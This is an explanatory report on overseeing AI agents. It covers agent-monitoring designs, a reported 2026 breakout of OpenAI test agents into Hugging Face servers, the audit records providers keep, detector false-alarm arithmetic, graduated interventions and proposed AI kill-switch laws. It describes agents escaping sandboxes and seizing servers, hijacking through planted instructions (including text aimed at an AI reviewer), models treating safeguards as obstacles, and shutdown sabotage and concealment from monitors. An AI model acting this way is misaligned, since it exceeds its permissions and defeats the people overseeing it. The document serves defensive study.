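Research is also hard to describe in advance. An agent looking for the cause of a strange result may have good reason to open a dataset nobody thought of when the task began. A narrow profile would block useful work, and a broad one would let a hijacked agent do more. Li's paper on the threat leaves open how users should set the limits of exploratory work.

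A violation shows that the agent went outside its profile but not why. An attacker may have redirected it, the model may have made a mistake, or the user may have changed her request without updating the profile. AEGIS would treat all three the same way. That is reasonable for stopping the activity, but someone still has to investigate before blaming an attacker or penalising the user.

Some harmful actions would also stay within a sensible profile. An agent allowed to edit project A's results could change a few numbers in them. It could also send a small amount of project A's data to its language model, over the same connection and within the same limit as its normal work. AEGIS doesn't check whether the results are correct or whether a message to the model contains more than it should.

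AEGIS also assumes that the agent can't take control of the computer's operating system, where the monitor runs. OpenAI's agents did that on machines in the company's test environment. AEGIS would be more useful against an ordinary agent that follows a malicious instruction than against one that can break out of its sandbox.

Finally, an organisation can use AEGIS only where it controls how the agent starts. The design links each profile to a scheduled job, so it wouldn't automatically cover an agent on a login node or one that sends commands from a researcher's laptop. The operator of a public website couldn't use it, because the operator doesn't know what task a visitor gave their agent.

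### Treating all intrusions alike or finding the operator

One response to these cases is to treat unauthorised activity the same way, whoever or whatever is behind it. Hugging Face's experience supports this. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen keys before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and it would have needed to do the same if the intruder had been a criminal. It also couldn't have waited to find out who was responsible, because the agents took control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours and identifying their operator took a week.

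An organisation that treated apparent accidents more leniently would also give attackers a reason to imitate them. A criminal could run an agent that seemed to be looking for benchmark answers, hoping that defenders would hesitate. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like its own, so defenders will have to deal with both accidental intrusions and deliberate attacks.

This approach doesn't stop the agent at its source. OpenAI's tests continued after Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July. On 19 July, agents took over more of OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs only after investigating that day's alert. Only the operator could shut the agents down, and it also had information that the victim lacked. OpenAI's records showed that its agents had used accounts on four outside services during the incident, so it could notify those services.

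This is the argument for building ways to identify and reach an agent's operator. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They point out that the most capable models depend on a few cloud providers, which can see traffic that victims can't. These companies aren't the ones currently looking for escaped systems, so Bollinger and colleagues propose formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors, and an international monitoring body that doesn't depend on AI developers.

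The researchers acknowledge that their proposal would help less with agents that run entirely on someone's own computer. It might not have caught OpenAI's agents either. OpenAI was running its own models for an internal test, so the most useful evidence was in its own logs, which an outside monitor would have seen only if OpenAI had shared them. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that he had personally asked OpenAI to release an edited record of what the agents did, but a victim without a contract usually has no right to demand one.

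The call of 17 July also shows that victims and AI companies need more than a way to contact each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already discussing the attack, but didn't realise that OpenAI's agents had caused it until three days later, when OpenAI asked about particular access keys. A useful channel would let a victim send specific evidence, such as account names, server names and a way to recognise the stolen keys, to several AI companies at once. Each company could then search its own records for a match.

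Evidence sent through such a channel may include private data or keys that still work, and a company that finds a match may be reluctant to admit it. An attacker could also send false evidence to get someone else's agents shut down. The companies would need to check each report before acting, which is another reason for the victim not to wait for their reply.

The evidence from July favours stopping the activity first, under the same rules that apply to any intruder, while looking for the operator at the same time. For most organisations, the search will rarely matter as much as it did for Hugging Face, because most intruders aren't AI companies that will cooperate once someone tells them. But asking takes little effort compared with spending a week not knowing who the operator is.

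With a hijacked agent, the organisation can usually reach the account holder straight away, and she can say what she asked the agent to do, even if she doesn't know what it did. Knowing that an agent was involved also matters because the repair is different. Changing a stolen password locks out a thief, but it won't help if hidden instructions in a shared log redirected the agent. Someone has to find and remove that file, because the next agent that reads it may follow the same instructions.

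## Securing audit rights and usable records

An audit after an incident has to establish which account acted, whether an agent was involved, what someone had told the agent to do, what it did, and who approved the action. If the agent was hijacked, the investigator also needs a record of what it read before it changed course, to find the file that redirected it. An organisation that asks for these records only after an incident may find that nobody kept them, or that whoever has them is not obliged to share them.

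### Who holds which record

| Record | Usual holder | What the receiving organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, requests, commands and jobs on its own systems | Receiving organisation | Logging that was on at the time |
| Programs running on the account holder's computer | Account holder or her employer | Their cooperation |
| Prompts, replies and tool calls | Provider, often with a copy on the computer where the agent ran | A customer agreement with the provider, or the account holder's help |
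| Approvals and permission settings | The agent's software, or a log server that the provider's customer runs | The customer's or account holder's help |
| Who rented a cloud machine and what it connected to | Cloud host | The host's cooperation or a court order |

A receiving organisation's ability to get an agent's records depends most on whether it is also the provider's customer. A university that buys an agent for its researchers can often retrieve the records itself. If a researcher pays for her own subscription, the university has to ask her for them. A shop visited by a customer's browsing agent is in a weaker position still, because it has no agreement with the provider, and the provider may owe the customer confidentiality.

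### What Anthropic and OpenAI record

Anthropic's most detailed record is the session transcript. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, organisations with a Claude Enterprise subscription can retrieve transcripts through the Compliance API, a service for exporting records. Transcripts are available for Claude Code, the chat built into the Chrome extension and several other products. Each contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, the tools Claude called and the text those tools returned. Anthropic records this on its own servers as requests reach the model, so the customer doesn't have to install anything on the user's machine.

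The service doesn't return Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a key from Anthropic's developer console, or reach Claude through another company's platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. Customers also have to request access, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. Anthropic captures local sessions only while the service is on, so a university that requests access after an incident will get no transcript of it.

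Claude Code can also send a log of events to a server that the customer runs. By default, the log omits the text of prompts and the details of commands, so it might show that Claude successfully ran a shell command for nine seconds, but not which command. Administrators can turn these details on and fix where the log goes. They also have to lock the setting that turns the log on, or a developer can switch it off.

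OpenAI offers similar records for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Governance* says business customers can export Codex prompts and responses with the user, time and model. Codex can also send its own event log to the customer. In an account of its internal security practice, OpenAI (2026) says this log includes approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that Codex's controls allowed or blocked.

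Anthropic and OpenAI keep the exportable records for very different periods. Anthropic stores captured local transcripts for six years by default. Customers can set another period, but the limit is 30 days for organisations that have set up Claude to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. A university that noticed missing files after six weeks could still retrieve a Claude transcript, but would have the Codex records only if it had already been saving them.

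For personal accounts, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets the company train models on it. Claude Code may also keep a copy on the user's machine for up to 30 days. An employer has no automatic right to either copy.

### A worked case: 400 deleted files

Suppose a cluster administrator learns on Monday that 400 data files are missing from a shared project folder. One researcher's account deleted them between 02:14 and 02:16 on Sunday, but she says she was asleep. The university has a Claude Enterprise subscription with transcripts and detailed event logs switched on. The cluster also records processes and file deletions, which many systems don't do by default.

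| Question | What the system logs show | What the agent's records add |
|---|---|---|
| Which account acted? | The researcher's, after a login from her usual address | The Claude account in use, which was also hers |
| Was an agent involved? | Claude Code started the shell that ran the deletion script | Claude's request to run the script |
| What had someone told it? | Nothing | Her prompt at 22:05, asking it to make room by removing temporary files |
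| What did it do? | Deleted 400 named files in two minutes | It listed the folder, wrote a script to delete files with "tmp" in their names, and ran it |
| Who approved it? | Nothing | An automatic approval, with no question put to the researcher |

The system logs alone don't show whether the researcher asked for exactly this deletion, the agent misunderstood a reasonable request, or a file contained hidden instructions. The transcript suggests a misunderstanding. A colleague had put "tmp" in the names of his temperature measurement files, and the agent took them for temporary files.

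The transcript would also help reveal a hijacking. When Claude reads a file with one of its tools, the contents appear in the transcript as that tool's result, separate from what the user typed. If the last result before the deletion contained an instruction for AI tools to empty the folder, the administrator would know which file to remove. But text from a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, appears as ordinary user content, so an instruction that someone planted there could look like the researcher's own.

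Approval records also need careful reading. Claude Code's event log gives the source of each decision. The value "user_temporary" means the user chose "Yes" at a prompt, while "config" means the software decided without asking. "Config" doesn't distinguish between a rule the user saved weeks ago, a rule an administrator set and the permission mode in use. A separate entry records changes of permission mode, which may help narrow down the source. Even a "Yes" shows only that the user pressed a key, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts approved a plainly dangerous command.

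The transcript cannot replace the system logs either. Anthropic warns that transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". In this case the transcript contains the script and whatever the script printed, but only the file system's log lists the 400 files. OpenAI similarly says that in its own investigations, ordinary security logs mostly show what happened and Codex logs help explain why.

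If the researcher had run Claude Code on her laptop, the cluster's logs would have shown no sign of an agent. If she had also used a personal subscription, she alone could have decided whether to share any of the evidence in the right-hand column.

### Rights to secure in advance

A duty to help an investigation is the easiest of these rights to secure, because it needs only a sentence in the rules that users already accept. The University of Arizona has such a sentence, but it doesn't define what help includes. A more useful version would require the account holder to preserve her agent's transcripts, settings and instruction files as soon as staff ask, and within a few days to hand over those from a stated period. Speed matters because the copy on her machine may last only 30 days.

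ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has two other clauses worth copying. ACCESS is an American programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers at many institutions. Its users must immediately report any suspected security breach or misuse of their credentials. They also accept that ACCESS uses logged information for monitoring and security, and may disclose it to cooperating organisations where necessary. One agent session can easily use machines at two universities, which might hesitate to share their logs with each other without such a clause. Users confirm their acceptance every 12 months, which makes it harder for them to claim they never saw the terms.

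An organisation also has to make its own systems produce records that fit together. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, recommends giving agents a separate route into each system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), instead of letting them work in a person's login session. The agent, the MCP service and the destination system would then each log the request, including who authorised it, for how long, and whether it succeeded. Staff could compare the three:

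- A request that appears in all three logs came through an approved agent.
- A request that reached the MCP service and the destination but is missing from the approved agents' logs probably came from an agent that nobody approved.
- A request in an agent's log with no match at the destination may mean that data went somewhere else.

Wharton also classes a request as unapproved agent access if it appears only in the destination's log. That inference is weaker, because a person using the ordinary website leaves the same pattern. It works only for functions that people have no other way to reach.

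The organisation needs a contract to obtain a supplier's records. Wharton calls for contracts that stop providers from training on university data and settle who responds to safety problems, but it doesn't offer wording for an audit clause. European law supplies part of one. A company that processes personal data for a customer must agree, under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to give the customer the information needed to show its compliance and to allow audits and inspections by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Article 33 requires the company to tell the customer about a personal data breach without undue delay.

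These rights concern personal data, so they might not help a laboratory whose agent deleted temperature readings. A contract can also require the supplier to preserve a session's records on request, provide them in a form the customer's tools can read, and report promptly when it learns that an agent exceeded its instructions. A small customer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so it may achieve more by choosing a subscription that includes exportable logs than by negotiating.

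An independent auditor can check whether a supplier keeps the logs it advertises and limits who can read them, without showing one customer another's data. But an annual inspection tests how the supplier works in general, so it won't explain what a particular agent did at a particular time.

### Limits on monitoring employees and users

The GDPR applies to agent logs because they are tied to named accounts. An employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for collecting them, and must tell staff about the monitoring. It may collect only what that purpose requires and must delete the records when it no longer needs them. Consent is seldom a sound basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Private companies more often rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they have to weigh against employees' privacy. National law can add conditions. In Germany, for example,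 works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior.

The European Court of Human Rights set out similar limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on an account he used for customer enquiries. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. The company's rule against private use was not enough by itself, and the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read the contents of his messages, or whether it could have achieved its aim less intrusively.

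An agent's transcript can reveal more than those messages. It contains what the employee typed and the text of the files the agent opened, and Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in it. An employee who asks an agent to tidy her documents may expose a medical letter to the person who reviews the transcript.

An organisation can reduce this intrusion by keeping basic facts about every session and opening the contents only for a named incident, for a stated period and with a second person's agreement. Claude Code hides prompts and commands by default, which suits the first stage. Wharton accepts a similar compromise, in which logs show that a request and its result happened and were related, but not what they contained. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* reads no content and shows users a notice. But basic facts can't reveal a misunderstanding or a hijacking, so the organisation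 still needs the contents to be kept somewhere.

Privacy rules can prevent a provider from keeping transcripts. Wharton says that agents handling student records and other sensitive personal data must run under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy. Under Anthropic's version, Anthropic retains neither the prompts nor the responses from Claude Code, so the Compliance API has no transcript to return. The provider would then have the least evidence about the sessions that involve the most sensitive data. An organisation can send Claude Code's event log to its own server, but it then has to protect a new store of sensitive data.

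The EU's AI Act contains logging duties, but they don't yet apply to most of the systems they cover. Deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers have a matching duty (DATUREX, *Art. 19 AI Act*). An amending regulation, which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July 2026, postponed these obligations. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Older compliance guides still give the earlier date.

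Even then, the duty won't cover every agent. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and a coding agent that manages research files would not normally qualify. The datenschutz notizen blog describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. Six months is a reasonable starting point for other agents too, but data protection law takes precedence over Article 26, so the article doesn't entitle an employer to store everyone's prompts. Article 26 also requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, but it doesn't give a website or computing centre damaged by somebody else's agent a right to the logs.

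### Where audit fails

An audit comes after the harm. The transcript in the worked case explains how 400 files were lost but does not restore them, and it is mainly useful for preventing another deletion.

A website lacks most of these rights against a stranger's agent. It can examine its own logs, but without a contract it may need a court order to get anything from the agent's provider. If the visitor has an account, the website's terms can require her to help. The website can close her account if she refuses, but that is little use against someone who opened the account for a single fraud.

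Records can also be missing or altered. An agent on a researcher's machine can usually change any file she can, including its own local transcript, so a careless deletion may remove the evidence along with the data. A copy on a server that her account can't write to is much safer. OpenAI exports its compliance records as log files that it describes as immutable, though customers still have to protect the copies they download.

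Anthropic's server-side transcripts can be incomplete as well. If a user's software sends back an earlier reply that doesn't match anything Anthropic captured, the transcript marks the reply's authorship as unverified. The label "not_captured" means that a message's content is unavailable, though it may have been stored at some point. In long sessions, the software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened.

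Sometimes a record is intact but doesn't show who made the request. When staff mention Claude in a Slack channel, it works under an identity that the whole organisation shares. Anthropic therefore warns customers not to rely on the user fields in its event log to identify the requester. The separate session record includes the name of the person who started the run only if the system recorded it.

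Even complete records can take too long to review. At the median rate that Zheng and colleagues measured on Harvard's cluster, an agent working for ten hours would issue about 2,100 commands. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly six hours to review them. Wharton recommends assigning staff who can see the logs of all connected systems and act on what they find. It expects the supply of such staff to limit how many systems a university can safely connect.

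### Automated review

A language model can read these logs much faster, as one did when Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion it suffered. OpenAI routinely uses an AI agent to investigate when security software reports unusual Codex activity on an employee's computer. The agent examines the original request, the tools Codex used, the approvals, the results and any blocked connections. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was normal, a harmless mistake or a real incident. This is a sensible use of automation because the model starts from a specific alert and people make the decision, although OpenAI doesn't say how often the analysis is wrong.

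Searching every session for serious incidents is harder. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 agent sessions a month, 10 of which involve a serious incident. A reviewer that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would report 9 incidents and about 100 false alarms. Staff would have to close about eleven harmless cases for each real one, and may start to skim. Simple rules can narrow the list before a model reads anything, for instance to sessions in which the agent deleted many files or contacted an unfamiliar address.

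The reviewing model also reads the text that may have misled the first agent. If Claude deleted a folder because of a hidden instruction, that instruction appears in the transcript, perhaps followed by a sentence telling any AI reviewer that the deletion was routine. The reviewer should therefore have no power to change systems or close cases, and it should compare the transcript with the system's own logs, which are harder for the attacker to write to. The reviewer can't make up for missing records, and its fluent explanation of an incomplete log may sound more certain than the evidence allows.

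The limits on monitoring also apply to automated reading. A model that reads every employee's prompts still processes personal data, and sending the logs to a second AI company creates another copy and another contract to audit. If the employer uses the system to evaluate staff behavior or performance, the system may itself fall within Annex III and become subject to its own logging requirements in December 2027.

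An organisation can test its reviewer by having people read a random sample of the sessions it passed, but this will detect only frequent misses. Even if 300 such sessions contained no incidents, as many as 1% of all passed sessions could still plausibly contain one, or about 100 sessions a month in this example. It is more efficient to stage incidents. Staff could have an agent delete dummy files after reading a planted instruction, then count how often the reviewer reports the incident.

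## Intervening when it is unclear who or what is acting

An agent can empty a folder in two minutes and an audit can take days, so an organisation sometimes has to act before it knows whose activity it is stopping. The University of Arizona's policy on AI agents lets staff suspend or end jobs, processes, sessions and agent activity when necessary to protect the cluster, research data or other users. They may act "proactively" when behaviour is "consistent with an autonomous or improperly supervised AI agent", even if they can't immediately tell what the user intended. They contact the user afterwards, "when practical", to find out what happened.

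### What triggers the right to intervene

"Consistent with" is a low standard. A script that keeps resubmitting failed jobs, or a researcher pasting in commands from a prepared list, can produce activity consistent with an unsupervised agent. Staff don't have to prove that an agent is present, but they still have to form an opinion on whether one is, and a user may object that she was only running a script. A better test, used on the University of Arizona's shorter web page, is whether the behaviour creates, or "reasonably appears likely to create", a risk to the system, its data or other users.

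Older clauses written without agents in mind can work just as well. Virginia Tech's acceptable-use policy for its clusters doesn't mention AI, but it lets staff kill a job without warning if the job runs heavy computation on a login node, wastes processors or sits idle in an interactive session. Repeat offenders receive formal warnings, then a suspension, and in severe cases lose their accounts permanently. Administrators can measure most of this conduct, and the rules apply equally to a person, a script and an agent.

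The ACCESS policy has the broadest clause. The organisations that grant access, the computing centres and even the project's lead researcher are "entitled to regulate, suspend or terminate your access", for no stated reason. The clause covers any new kind of software, but users can't tell from it what would get them suspended, and staff have no standard to apply. ACCESS also forbids users to let "automated processes not initiated by you" use their accounts. That rule doesn't clearly cover a hijacked agent, because the user started it.

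When a rule triggers intervention based on conduct, staff don't need to prove that an agent was involved, because the harm is the same either way. If one account submits 600 jobs in ten minutes, the scheduler slows down for everybody. Staff can enforce a limit of 100 jobs in ten minutes by counting jobs, whereas to enforce a ban on unsupervised agents they would have to show that an agent submitted the jobs and that nobody was supervising it. The user can dispute the count, but typing every command herself doesn't exempt her from the limit.

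However, numerical limits miss harm that involves little activity, such as a hijacked agent copying one confidential file. A centre therefore also needs the power to act when something reasonably appears risky, and should require staff to record what they saw. A suitable clause might read: "Staff may slow, pause or end any activity that exceeds the published limits or reasonably appears likely to cause harm, whoever or whatever started it."

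### Six steps, from a slowdown to revoked credentials

Most suspicions don't justify a complete shutdown. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when its behaviour deteriorates, for example by narrowing its range of actions, lowering its limits or requiring extra approvals. The paper specifies these responses but doesn't test them. An organisation can apply the same idea to a session when it is unclear who or what is acting.

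| Step | What the organisation does | What it costs a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps requests, jobs or deletions in a given time | A delay, which she may not notice |
| Challenge | Asks the visitor to pass a check, such as a CAPTCHA | A few seconds, or the whole visit if she can't complete it |
| Human confirmation | Asks the account holder to approve an action by phone or email | About a minute, or a night's delay if she is asleep |
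| Read-only access | Lets the session view things but not change, buy or send them | She can't finish the task |
| Suspended session | Pauses the work or logs the session out | Lost time and perhaps unsaved work |
| Revoked credentials | Cancels passwords, keys and other means of access | Everything that depends on them stops until she gets new ones |

A rate limit set well above human speed suits the most doubtful cases because few people will reach it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that many agents edit, points out that agents can produce contributions with very little effort. Slowing an agent down makes harmful contributions take longer, though a patient attacker can stay under the limit. Suspending the agent's privileges limits the damage directly.

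A challenge tests whether the visitor can do something that is supposed to be hard for software, but some agents now pass every common barrier. Asking the account holder for confirmation is usually stronger because the request reaches her through a separate channel. A thief who has only the password can't confirm, while a customer who sent an agent can approve the order and let the agent continue. If an attacker may have hijacked the agent, the message has to describe the action, such as sending 3,200 files to an outside address, because an account holder asked only whether she had logged in would truthfully answer yes.

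*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a step called "narrow", similar to read-only access, in which an agent keeps only some of its permissions. The change has to reach every system that checks those permissions while the agent is running. If a shop blocks purchases on its website but not through its phone app, the agent may still be able to buy. Read-only access is also the wrong response to suspected data theft, because stealing data only requires reading it.

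Suspending a session is easier to undo than revoking a key, so it is the better choice when staff are unsure. Revoking the key is necessary if someone may have copied it, since that person could otherwise open a new session. But this might also stop other work that uses the same key, such as a laboratory's nightly data transfers.

### When most alarms are false

The right step depends partly on how often alarms are correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, because attacks are rare.

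Suppose an online shop has 100,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so only 8.7% of the alarms are correct.

Now suppose that each attack the shop fails to stop costs it 100, and each customer it wrongly blocks costs 20 in lost sales and complaints. A challenge costs 1 for each customer who has to complete it. The shop could respond to the alarms in several ways:

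| Response to an alarm | Loss from attacks | Cost of bothering customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Block the session | 500 | 19,980 | 20,480 |
| Challenge that stops 90% of flagged attackers | 1,450 | 999 | 2,449 |
| Challenge that stops 10% of flagged attackers | 9,050 | 999 | 10,049 |

Blocking every flagged session prevents 9,500 of losses but costs 19,980, so the shop would lose less by ignoring its detector. A challenge cuts the total cost by about three quarters if it stops most attackers, but costs slightly more than doing nothing if it stops only one in ten.

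In general, a response is worthwhile if

*s* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the share of alarms that are right, *s* the share of flagged attackers that the response stops, *L* the loss from an attack and *c* the cost to a wrongly flagged customer. Blocking stops them all, so *s* is 1, and at these prices *p* has to exceed one in six. The detector would reach that level if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.48% of harmless sessions. Blocking would also pay with the existing detector if each attack cost more than about 210, so a bank might reasonably block sessions that a bookshop should only challenge.

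The challenge has to stop at least 10.5% of flagged attackers to pay for itself. But some customers will fail it or give up. If 5% of wrongly flagged customers do, at a cost of 20 each, the total cost of the challenge doubles and it has to stop 21%. A phone confirmation that cost 3 would have to stop about 32%, which seems likely against thieves who have only a password. These figures assume that attackers the shop stops don't come back.

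Real detectors can be much worse than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that scored 0.879 on a common measure, meaning it would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the shop's attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of alerts would be right, so the shop would bother 249 customers for each attacker it caught. Even a challenge that stopped every attacker would cost 249 to prevent a loss of 100.

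Test results can hide this problem if the test contains too many bad sessions. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct on a dataset where 87% of agent runs had failed. At the detector's main setting, that share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. That is sensible when people review every alert, but the choice should also account for harm to users, especially when software responds automatically.

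A shop can reduce the share of its alarms that are false by checking fewer sessions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose 90 of the shop's 100 attackers try to change a delivery address, and only 5,000 sessions include such a change. If the shop runs the same detector on those sessions alone, it gets about 86 true alarms and 49 false ones. Blocking the flagged sessions costs about 980 and prevents losses of 8,550. The shop misses the other ten attackers, but it still does far better than if it blocked every flagged session across the whole site.

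Waiting for more evidence can help too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times. A shop might, for instance, act only on a second alarm. This would leave about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones if the detector's errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because a customer who types unusually will probably trigger the detector again. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that false positives fall quickly as a system requires more matching signs, but that the system eventually misses real targets. Waiting also gives an attacker more time to act.

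### How interventions fail

Agents often act faster than staff can respond. At the median pace on Harvard's cluster, an agent issues more than 200 commands an hour, and Hugging Face's intruder did most of its damage over a weekend. Software should therefore take the mild, reversible steps, while a person on call decides on suspensions and revocations. An automatic pause after 50 deletions would have saved 350 of the 400 files deleted while the researcher slept.

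Automatic restrictions can miss a gradual decline in an agent's behaviour. In the simulations in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a policy called TRAP promptly reduced an agent's authority when its behaviour worsened abruptly. When the same decline was gradual, the restriction didn't trigger, and the agent kept too much authority for most of that period. The simulations used artificial data and no actual agent, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice. Still, a centre can guard against it with little effort by limiting total deletions or jobs per day as well as per minute.

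An intervention can also destroy legitimate work. Virginia Tech warns users to save frequently because staff and the scheduler may cancel idle sessions, and ACCESS makes users responsible for their own backups. That advice is reasonable, but a researcher whose simulation is stopped in its sixtieth hour may still lose days of work. Slurm lets administrators pause a running job and resume it later, or prevent queued jobs from starting. They can also send a job a signal before ending it, so that a program written to handle the signal can save its progress. A paused job still occupies memory and may lose its network connections, so pausing works better for hours than for weeks. A shop that intervenes should either complete or cancel any order already in progress, so that it doesn't charge the customer for something it never sends.

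An agent may keep acting after staff kill the process they can see, because queued jobs, scheduled tasks, other login sessions and copied keys may be untouched. Even an agent that is not hostile may look for one of these routes. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that training on completing tasks can teach a model to treat any obstacle, including a safeguard, as something to get past. Staff should restrict the whole account or project, check everything the account can still use, and watch for the same conduct elsewhere. A website has fewer options against visitors without accounts, who can return from another address.

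The refusal should be clear, because an agent that receives only a vague error may reasonably try again. Under *Deliberative Curation*, agents and their operators can look up whether a restriction applies, partly because some agents remember nothing from one run to the next. A message that staff have suspended the account, with a contact address, gives a cooperative agent a reason to stop and its user a way to respond. The message shouldn't reveal exactly which signs the detector uses.

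An average error rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 2,000 of the shop's harmless sessions come from people who use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of them. They would account for 300 of the 999 false alarms, although they make up only 2% of the harmless sessions. The same customers would also face repeated challenges. The shop can check error rates for such groups and record which customers have confirmed an order before. Staff discretion can also be unfair, for example if staff phone a professor about her jobs but cancel a student's. Published limits and a written reason for each exception make such unfairness easier to notice.

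The Arizona, Virginia Tech and ACCESS policies describe no way to appeal a wrongful suspension, though a university's general rules may provide one. Staff should tell a suspended user at once what they observed, what they stopped and whom to contact, by phone or at a second address if the suspension has cut off her university email. Someone other than the person who imposed the suspension should review it, perhaps within one working day, and a temporary suspension should expire unless staff renew it. If someone may have stolen the user's credentials, staff should restore her access only after she has replaced them.

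### Stopping access and stopping the agent

These steps control what an agent can do on the organisation's own systems, but they don't necessarily stop the agent. If a researcher's agent runs on her laptop and the cluster ends its session, the model receives an error message and chooses another action. It might log in again or start work on a different university's computers. Only the agent's operator can shut it down, by closing the program or stopping the machine it runs on. If the operator relies on another company's model, that company can suspend the account, which cuts off the agent's access to the model. No company can do this if the operator runs an open-weight model on her own hardware.

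In July, Hugging Face protected itself by shutting the intruder out, but OpenAI's agents kept running. A receiving organisation that blocks an agent should therefore also ask the account holder to stop the agent, or contact the provider if it can identify one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the US government order an AI company to stop its own systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. They cited the attack as an example, but the draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything publicly about it.

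The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down an AI system, stop it from producing output, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or returning it to an earlier version. These resemble the graduated steps that a computing centre or shop can take, but they act on the AI system itself.

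The requirements would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. A company would have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
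- concealment by the system of its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Once DHS had determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS didn't decide within five days, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A fast appeal that doesn't suspend the order makes sense in an emergency, but when a centre pauses an ordinary user's session, it is fairer to restore access if nobody reviews the case in time.

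The bill might not have helped in July, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't separately define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the exclusion would still have applied.

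DHS would also have to know which company to send its order to, and in July, tracing the attack to OpenAI took a week. The bill gives the victim no right to demand a shutdown. A company also can't remotely stop an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber.

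Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that such a broad requirement might extend to search engines and medical software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.
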